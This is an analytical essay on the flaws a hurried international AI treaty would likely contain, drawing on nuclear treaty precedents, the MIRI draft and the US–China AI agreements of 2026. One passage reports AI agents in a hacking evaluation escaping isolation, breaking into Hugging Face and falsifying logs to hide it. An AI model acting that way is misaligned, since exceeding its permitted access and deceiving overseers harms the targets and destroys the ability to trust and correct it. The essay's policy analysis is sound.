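# Design flaws a rushed international AI agreement would be likely to contain

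## What a hurried AI agreement would have to settle

An international AI agreement is a set of written commitments by which states limit how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use AI. Many of the international initiatives so far rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). In 2026 more governments began to ask for firmer commitments. On 21 September the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of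 AI risks*). The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

A serious incident could change that position quickly. Suppose that an AI system shuts down hospitals and power grids in several countries, and that heads of government promise their publics a treaty within months. Their diplomats must then choose actual words and numbers. The result would be a hurried agreement, meaning one that states negotiate in weeks or months under the pressure of a recent crisis. Whatever the incident was, its drafters would face five choices:

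1. What the agreement limits. States can ban, license or monitor AI systems according to the amount of computation used to build them (a compute threshold) or according to what the systems prove able to do in tests (a capability threshold).
2. How one party, meaning a state bound by the agreement, checks that another is keeping its commitments. This is verification, and it can involve inspectors in data centres, records of chip sales, satellites or whistleblowers.
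3. Who holds which rights: who votes, who has a veto, and who may carry on with work that others must give up.
4. Whether the limits reach models that a developer has already published for anyone to download.
5. How the parties change the text once the technology has moved on.

Negotiators still make a choice when they leave a point out. If the text has no clause on published models, every party will interpret the omission in its own favour. If it has no procedure for changes, the original numbers will stand until all the parties agree to a new treaty.

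### Training, weights and computation

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, an automated process that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve by some measure. Training usually begins with pre-training on very large datasets, from which the model learns general patterns. Post-training is any further training, for example to make the model follow instructions or to improve it at a particular kind of task. Running the finished model without changing its weights is called inference.

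The same chips can do all of this work, which makes it harder to forbid only some of it. But the kinds of work differ physically in how much data the chips must exchange. Scher (2025) explained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that chips sharing a large training run typically have to exchange weight updates at every step, whereas groups of chips that only run a finished model need to exchange very little.

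A model's weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and can train it further with far less computing power than the original developer used. A model has open weights when its developer publishes that file.

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a worked example. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Working at 8-bit precision doubles that speed, but the example assumes that chips achieve only half of their theoretical maximum. Sixteen chips would therefore perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations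 a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

The example shows why compute thresholds appeal to treaty drafters. A FLOP total converts into a number of chips running for a number of days, and an inspector can count chips. Training compute also tends to rise with a model's abilities, although Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that this is only an observed regularity. The threshold still needs careful wording. Researchers disagree over whether the count should cover only pre-training or also post-training and inference, and Scher and colleagues had to add a rule on number formats because an operation at 8-bit precision is less work than one at 16-bit.

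### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Treaties acquire legal force in stages, and leaders directly control only the first, signing. A government that signs endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. It consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, usually after approval at home. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. A treaty enters into force, and its obligations begin, when a condition in its text is met, typically a certain number of ratifications.

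A treaty can take years to enter into force after it is signed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, and it entered into force in 1994. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days from entry into force to locate their larger groups of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. If entry into force took as long as it did for START, that work would begin about three years after signing. States can shorten the wait, and in a crisis probably would, by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally or by choosing a form of agreement that needs no parliamentary vote. Otherwise, numbers that negotiators picked in a few weeks may be years old when they become binding.

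### Why haste would affect the wording

Negotiators who are short of time are likely to copy text and numbers already in circulation, postpone disputed terms, accept ambiguous wording that everyone can sign, and rely on whoever holds the technical information. Diplomats do all of this even when they have time, but haste makes each shortcut more tempting and leaves less time to notice the damage.

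There is plenty of evidence that treaties copy earlier ones. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig found that at least one hundred trade agreements take 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019). In *Boilerplate in International Economic Law* (2021), Poulsen and Waibel point out that standard wording saves drafting and bargaining, and that government lawyers barely need to review a clause they have already cleared. Romania signed more than one investment treaty a month in 1994 and 1995, which Poulsen and Waibel think would have been impossible without ready-made text.

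The problems tend to appear later. Poulsen and Waibel suggest that negotiators can become anchored to existing language and are unlikely to fully weigh improbable but severe risks, and that officials without expertise are less likely to know what to look for. Copying also spreads faults. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice found a standard arbitration clause in the treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia incompatible with EU law, and as a result, two years later, EU members terminated more than one hundred treaties with each other.

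AI has no comparable stock of tested clauses, but existing laws and proposals do contain compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 in both President Biden's executive order on AI and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds: 10^21 from the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. The highest of all these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. The thresholds also serve different purposes. The EU's identifies models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and the one in the executive order triggered a duty to report. Bilge's marks the point above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. If drafters copied 10^26 from a reporting rule into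 a ban, they would be using a familiar number that nobody had chosen for that purpose.

Putting off disputed terms is easier to defend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which confines nuclear weapons to the states that already had them, left the details of inspection to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues cite this precedent for leaving some matters, including the exact definition of an AI chip, to annexes that do not yet exist. But the IAEA had been operating since 1957, more than a decade before the treaty took effect. No such body exists for AI, as the MIRI team notes in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hurried AI agreement would therefore leave its unsettled questions to an institution it still had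 to create.

States that disagree may sign an agreement only if its wording is ambiguous. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) tried to measure how much such wording weakens compliance. Most treaties are useless for this because negotiators keep vague wording for controversial items, which governments might neglect even if the text were firm. Linos and Pegram therefore studied the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding set of standards for national human rights institutions that states had had almost no chance to weaken, and tracked 22 safeguards in 107 countries. Both democracies and authoritarian states kept closely to the firm terms, but authoritarian states either did nothing on the flexible ones or reduced their efforts. In a shorter account, Linos and Pegram warn that weak wording on a disputed item may do more harm than leaving it out,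 because states put their effort into the firm items instead. Human rights commissions are very different from data centres, but a state that thinks it is in a race has, if anything, more reason to exploit loose wording. Some understandings are never written down. What Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 about human control of military AI appeared in no written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

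The remaining problem is that governments rely on AI companies for technical knowledge. Guterres said in Barbados that governments are too often "playing catch-up", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported, and President Macron told the General Assembly that states must be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on a handful of private actors. A minister who has a month to find out how much computing power is dangerous will ask the companies that own the computers. Their advice may not be hostile to regulation. In September 2026 the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the UN for controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). But a government without its own experts cannot tell whether the number the companies suggest is sound or just convenient for them.

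Research on time pressure itself is more mixed. Pinfari (2011), in *Time to Agree*, compared 68 episodes of negotiation over territorial conflicts, scoring how far each case fit categories such as "high time pressure" and looking for the combinations that went with a given outcome. Time pressure sometimes went with broad agreements, but only low pressure, or none, went with durable ones, and the harm was greatest where the issues were many and complex. The doctoral thesis behind the article, Pinfari (2010), *Time to agree*, also examined the Dayton and Camp David talks closely and concluded that in negotiations of that type a deadline helps only when the deadlock is limited in scope. An agreement on chips, research and inspections would be much broader. Still, mediators often impose deadlines because talks are stuck, so some of the fragile agreements in the sample may have been fragile for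 reasons unrelated to the deadline.

Laboratory studies add further conditions. *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986) found that high time pressure led to poor outcomes only when the negotiators were self-interested. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) reported an experiment in which time pressure led to more agreements when people bargained for themselves, but more impasses when they bargained for constituents. Diplomats bargain for constituents, so the most common result of haste might be no treaty at all. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis, found significant effects that depended heavily on the situation, with a stronger effect on negotiators' strategy in simple negotiations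 than in complex ones. This is in tension with Pinfari's result, although that result concerns the durability of settlements rather than negotiators' strategy.

None of these studies looked at the wording of an arms control treaty, so the idea that haste produces faults in the five choices is a hypothesis that has to be tested against treaty texts. It would be weaker if treaties concluded soon after a crisis turned out to be as precise and lasting as those negotiated more slowly, or if the slower ones had the same gaps.

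### The MIRI draft

One draft agreement that was not written in a hurry is available for comparison. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the full draft in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely, which may take decades. The MIRI team fears that such a system would lead to human extinction. Readers who doubt this can still learn from the draft's detailed clauses on matters that any agreement about computing would have to cover.

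A coalition led by the United States and China, at first the only members of its governing council, would restrict the inputs to AI development. The parties would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspection. They would also ban research that advances general AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computing alone would still let developers improve models through better algorithms. The draft provides for export controls against states outside the coalition, then sanctions, and as a last resort action to disrupt a dangerous project. A technical body could change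 the limits quickly, subject to the council's veto.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they believe fewer than the present course does. They ask readers to treat the plan's numbers "only as guesses". The threshold for chip clusters, for example, was eight H100-equivalents in Scher's talk of August 2025 and sixteen by November, and according to the commentary on the November text, it may have to return to eight.

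The MIRI team had no deadline for this draft. It could revise the text, collect precedents for each article and explain its choices at length, so any flaw that remains is likely to be worse in a text that diplomats finish in ten weeks. This may not hold for every flaw, because the MIRI team describes itself, in the version that accompanies the book, as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Experienced treaty lawyers might avoid some of its mistakes even in a hurry. But those lawyers would be writing for delegations with their own reasons to weaken the text. The MIRI team never faced that pressure, which probably outweighs the gain in legal skill.

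## Two nuclear treaties concluded within a year of a crisis

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 and the two conventions on nuclear accidents of September 1986 come close to being hurried agreements. Negotiators from three governments finished the first in ten days, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Experts from 62 countries drafted the other two in four weeks, in the summer after the Chernobyl accident. All three texts have gaps, but haste may not have caused them. Negotiators may have seen a gap and considered better wording but failed to agree on it, in which case another year of talks might not have helped. The records of the talks help to show whether haste or disagreement caused a gap. What governments did later, when they had time to correct the text, also helps, but it is weaker evidence because changing a treaty is so laborious that states often keep wording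 nobody likes.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed in this treaty to give up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had argued about a test ban for eight years. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history published with the text, concern about fallout grew after March 1954, when an American bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the predicted force and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals of May 1955. In 1958 experts meeting in Geneva designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. The three powers then negotiated almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962. They did not reach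 agreement, but by the end each knew well what the others would accept.

In 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed what became the final bargain, a ban that left out underground tests, but the Soviet Union turned it down. Premier Khrushchev called for such a ban in a speech on 2 July 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, the negotiators initialled a text on 25 July, and ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty entered into force on 10 October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The missile crisis probably made both leaders keener to reach an agreement, though the State Department's history does not mention the crisis. It did not supply the wording, most of which the three governments had been discussing for years.

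The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Other countries can detect an explosion in the air from a distance, but a small one underground looks much like an earthquake. The Geneva experts had accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and American tests then showed that the recommended ways of telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had believed. The Soviet Union would allow at most three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States lowered its demand to seven. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area the inspectors could search, what nationality they should have, and which tremors would justify a visit. In Moscow the negotiators dropped the subject and banned tests only in the environments where both sides trusted their own equipment to detect them.

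Disagreement explains the treaty's largest gap much better than haste does. A few more weeks might have closed the difference between three and seven, but the other disputes would have remained. The Soviet Union had also claimed that national monitoring stations and automatic devices made any international inspection unnecessary, and eight years had not been enough to resolve this. The negotiators responded sensibly by banning what they could check.

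The treaty let testing continue underground. States have carried out roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three quarters of them underground, and well over a thousand of the underground tests came after the treaty. But the average radiation dose that people received from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than nine tenths by the end of the century, even though two states that never signed kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. This decline may have made a full ban harder to obtain, because fear of fallout had sustained public interest in the talks.

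Article I of the treaty commits its parties to seeking a permanent end to all tests, and Article II appears to offer a way to achieve it. Any party may propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties ask for a conference, the three founders (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) must convene one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three founders. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to every environment. Enough parties supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. The United States told the participants that it would block any amendment. The conference adopted none, but voted 74 to 2, with the United States and Britain against, to have its president continue consultations. Governments later negotiated a comprehensive ban as a separate treaty, which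 opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force.

The three governments that wrote the treaty deliberately gave themselves a veto over changes to it. Speed may have helped them secure it, because finishing quickly was easier with only three delegations, and none of the states that would later want to change the treaty was there to object to Article II. But the three powers would have wanted the veto in a slower negotiation too, and could have refused to sign without it.

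Haste more plausibly explains the flaws in the clause on underground explosions that leak. The clause bans any underground explosion that causes "radioactive debris to be present" outside the territory of the country conducting it, but it sets no minimum quantity, provides no method of measurement, and assigns nobody to decide whether a breach has occurred. Some underground tests did leak across borders, and the United States and the Soviet Union complained to each other about them. More time might not have helped, though, because agreeing on a quantity would have required agreeing on how to measure it, which would have reopened the argument about monitoring. The drafting was careful elsewhere. The ban covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests because, as Acting Secretary of State Ball explained to President Kennedy, nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a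 weapon test without additional controls.

### The Chernobyl conventions of 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, on 26 September, the General Conference of the IAEA adopted two conventions. Under the Early Notification Convention, a state that has a nuclear accident must warn any other state the radiation may affect. The Assistance Convention sets out how states ask for help after an accident, and on what terms others provide it. The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day of adoption, so it entered into force about a month later, on 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties to it, four of them international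 organisations.

These texts had precursors too. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how the IAEA's members tried in the 1960s to draft a treaty on emergency assistance and gave up. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands asked for a convention. Other members expected one to take too long, so the IAEA began with voluntary guidelines. In 1984 it issued a set on emergency assistance, and in 1985 it issued another on which events to report and what information to exchange. When government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986, they could therefore work from these guidelines and from draft conventions that the IAEA's staff had prepared.

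At their final session, on 15 August, the delegates mostly congratulated one another and then listed faults in the result. The minutes appear in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

Many of the complaints concerned what triggers the duty to notify. Under Article 1 a state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Nobody had defined this phrase. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country where the accident happened would judge both what counted as significant and how likely it was that another state would be affected. The Swiss expert added that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and would probably do so again. Portugal and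 Canada asked for the matter to go back to the IAEA's governing bodies.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a state should also have to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. This test would have been much more objective, since an evacuation is easier to establish than "significance". According to the Italian expert, some delegations rejected the proposal as outside the group's mandate. The Argentine expert complained that the drafters had also passed over recommendations in the 1985 guidelines, including the chapter on reportable events. The vagueness was therefore not simply an oversight, though haste contributed to it. Setting a radiation level as the trigger would have required scientific work that nobody could finish in four weeks, and the chairman named common terms and measurements as a high priority for afterwards. The General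 Conference adopted the phrase unchanged six weeks later.

Haste is a more convincing explanation for several smaller faults, in which no delegation seems to have had an interest:

- Under Article 4 the IAEA must pass on the first warning to every state that may be affected. Its duty to pass on the details that follow, on request, covers only parties to the convention, IAEA members and certain international organisations. An affected state outside both groups would have to rely on the country that had the accident. The Argentine expert pointed this out on the last day, and the gap is still there.
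- A state must report the accident's "exact location where appropriate". Canada felt obliged to put on record that it took "where appropriate" to apply to "exact", and not to "location".
- The Australian expert observed that delegates had no common understanding of "transboundary".
- The Assistance Convention covers any "radiological emergency" without defining one. In an article of 1989, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, the lawyer Berthold Moser noted that the term could include damage from the testing or even the wartime use of nuclear weapons, and recommended an amendment to settle the point.

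A few more weeks with a competent drafting committee would probably have removed most of these.

The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. India, France, Japan and four other countries wanted it to cover every nuclear accident. The American expert objected on national security grounds and argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report. Under Article 3, a compromise reached on the final day, states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover, which they were already free to do. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily. India did not block the text, but its expert called the conventions "flawed by congenital defects".

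Disagreement caused this gap, and the deadline may even have narrowed it slightly. Until the day before, the American expert was under instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. He said he was giving way because national leaders and the public urgently wanted a convention, and that it would be irresponsible not to. Pressure also moved the other side. Spain had repeatedly declared that it would stay out of any convention without a wider scope, but it joined the consensus. It is impossible to know whether the advocates of full coverage would have won more in a slower negotiation. Writing three years later, Moser attributed the omission to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their military sector, and a longer meeting would not have changed that.

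The notification convention also has no provisions for verification, so it gives nobody the right to inspect a plant where an accident may have happened. An affected state can ask for more information, and the other state must reply promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". France's expert maintained that governments implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger national security. Disputes can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may exempt itself from both when it joins. China did so, according to the IAEA's list of declarations.

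Other countries can detect a large release of radiation, which makes up for some of what the convention's text lacks. Swedish instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the accident, and a state that concealed a large release today would probably be found out in the same way. But this would happen late, and the convention is meant to provide early warning. The complaints on the last day were mainly about scope, definitions and liability, which suggests that few governments were eager for foreign inspectors. The slower treaty that followed is better evidence of their attitude to inspection.

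### The slower treaty and the failed amendment of 2015

Governments concluded the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with preventing accidents at power plants, in 1994. Eight years had passed since Chernobyl, so its drafters were in no great hurry, yet its terms are not noticeably firmer than the weak terms of 1986. This suggests that haste did not cause the earlier weakness. The preamble, in the copy published by Albania's institute of public health (ISHP, 2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The parties committed to general principles rather than detailed standards, and other governments check their performance by discussing national reports at regular meetings. The 1994 convention is also narrower in one respect, because it applies only to civil power plants on land, whereas the notification convention covers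 every reactor "wherever located", including military ones.

The comparison is imperfect because a duty to run plants safely costs far more than a duty to report accidents, which gave states stronger reasons to weaken the 1994 convention. A hurried version might also have been even weaker. But the convention shows that governments with years to negotiate can choose general wording and leave out inspections.

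States worked around the 1986 texts rather than rewriting them. The IAEA has had a technical manual since 1989 on carrying out the practical duties in both conventions, and its emergency centre now helps to coordinate the response to radiation emergencies whatever their cause. A 1988 protocol linked the two existing systems of liability for nuclear damage, a subject on which Austria had called for urgent work during the final session in Vienna. These measures help states that want to cooperate, but they do not constrain a state that decides its accident was not significant.

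The next large accident, at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, renewed interest in the rules. Ten days later, the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, told the agency's board that the emergency framework "reflects the realities of the 1980s, not of the 21st century", Diplomatic Courier reports. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety held an extraordinary meeting to consider what the accident meant for their review process (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2013). According to the IAEA, however, the main emphasis was on carrying out existing treaties effectively and strengthening the rules on liability.

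Switzerland proposed strengthening the 1994 convention with an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Operators of existing plants would have had to use the same objectives to guide improvements. A diplomatic conference considered the amendment in Vienna in February 2015. The United States and other countries opposed it, and the delegates could not reach consensus. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar objectives as principles but is not legally binding.

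This result came almost four years after Fukushima, so haste does not explain it. The long delay may have reduced the chances of a binding text. In August 1986 delegations gave up positions within a day because the public was waiting for a convention, and by 2015 that pressure had largely gone. This is a guess about motives, and the Swiss proposal would have been expensive at any time. Still, it is a reason to doubt that postponing difficult clauses until after a crisis will generally produce better ones.

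### Crises that produced no treaty

Both cases were chosen because they produced a treaty, which makes crises look more productive than they are. Other crises in the same history led to nothing binding for a long time. The test ban treaty came nine years after the contamination of the Japanese fishing boat in 1954. Three Mile Island led to guidelines, although three governments wanted a convention, and Fukushima led to a declaration. Mosterd and Rutte's finding that time pressure leads to impasses when people bargain for constituents would fit such cases, but the governments involved may simply not have wanted a treaty. We therefore can't learn much about how often haste prevents a treaty by looking only at treaties that exist.

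Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. They count Chernobyl and the financial crisis of 2007–08 among the shocks that led to lasting international rules, and treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a cautionary case. In their view, crises often produce governance, but not reliably good governance, and the results are best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place. They therefore recommend drafting treaty frameworks before an AI crisis happens.

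The minutes from Vienna have limits as evidence too. Delegates were speaking to their own governments as well as to each other, and they could put a complaint on record without consequence. Some may have blamed other delegations for wording that they were happy to accept. There is also no slowly negotiated version of the same treaty for comparison, so whether a flaw came from haste or from disagreement remains a matter of judgement, especially for the undefined trigger.

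Both negotiations also took place under unusually good conditions. The three powers in Moscow had already held eight years of talks, and the experts in Vienna had guidelines, draft texts and an established agency to carry out the work. Radiation crosses borders, so other governments can measure it. The drafters of a hurried AI agreement would have only a few unofficial drafts and no equivalent agency, and they would be regulating activity that often leaves no trace abroad. They would have many more terms to define for the first time. Their text would probably contain more small errors than the experts made in August 1986.

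## The AI agreements of September 2026 and what they leave undefined

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks largely by itself, for example by running programs and visiting websites. These agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and should have been isolated from the internet and from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached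 a government health data portal.

Two agreements followed within about ten weeks. On 25 and 26 September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. On 29 September six American companies signed an accord with President Trump.

Before the incident, Trump and President Xi had already agreed to hold a US–China dialogue on AI. They did so when they met in Beijing in May, as a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By 21 July officials were planning talks for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The events of July may have had more influence on the incident channel than on the dialogue. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue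 and incident channel*, reports that at talks before the September summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Those talks took place the weekend before the summit, so officials had less than a week to work out the details unless they had already discussed the idea in private.

### One understanding, two statements

The two governments issued separate statements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American statement, a passage in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash, gives the Chinese statement in English.

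| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Status | "established" | "agreed to establish" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

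The two versions match closely except for the name. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reports, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

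This difference would matter a great deal in a binding text, though it hardly matters while American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent by the MIRI draft's definition, so the break-in would not have qualified as a super intelligence incident.

The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A ministry spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that the United Nations should have a central role. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed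 to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. After the May summit, both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called "a mutually useful ambiguity". The September wording is similarly useful because each government can describe the dialogue to its own public as it likes. Another month of drafting would not have settled the dialogue's purpose, because the governments want different things from it.

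### What would count as an incident

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who will operate the channel, or what one side must tell the other. Within hours of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the trigger was undefined. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, still could not report who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Both statements omit even the reference to national security in the original American proposal. Officials may have settled more in private, and they would have a reason to keep a list of triggers secret, since an attacker could use it to learn how much would go unreported.

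Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. This would permit warnings but not require them, and governments are already free to send them. The nuclear powers accepted much the same arrangement for weapons accidents in 1986.

Berkowitz notes that some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Leaders use a hotline when they see fit, so it needs very little drafting, whereas a duty to notify needs a threshold. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on which of these to pass on, and would probably need technical staff, either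 in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The analysts had different incidents in mind:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, but not the one at the Australian health portal.
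- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she said, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

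Sisson's distinction is sensible, but it would have been difficult to apply in July. Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked several days before OpenAI worked out that the attack came from its own test. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from American systems and might well have taken it for a deliberate attack. Even with domestic reporting rules, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI knew there was something to report. A useful threshold would therefore have to cover suspected incidents, and the country under attack would have to be able to ask questions and expect a quick answer. This mattered less for the Chernobyl conventions, because a reactor's operator normally knows when there has been an accident.

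### What happened in November

Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned two other possible subjects: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

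Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

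Whether the promised exchange took place depends on what counts as one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House meant the Shenzhen summit, in which case a conversation between the presidents would count. English-language coverage up to 24 November mentioned no separate session of the dialogue and gave no indication that the incident channel was working, though officials may have met quietly. The two leaders were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

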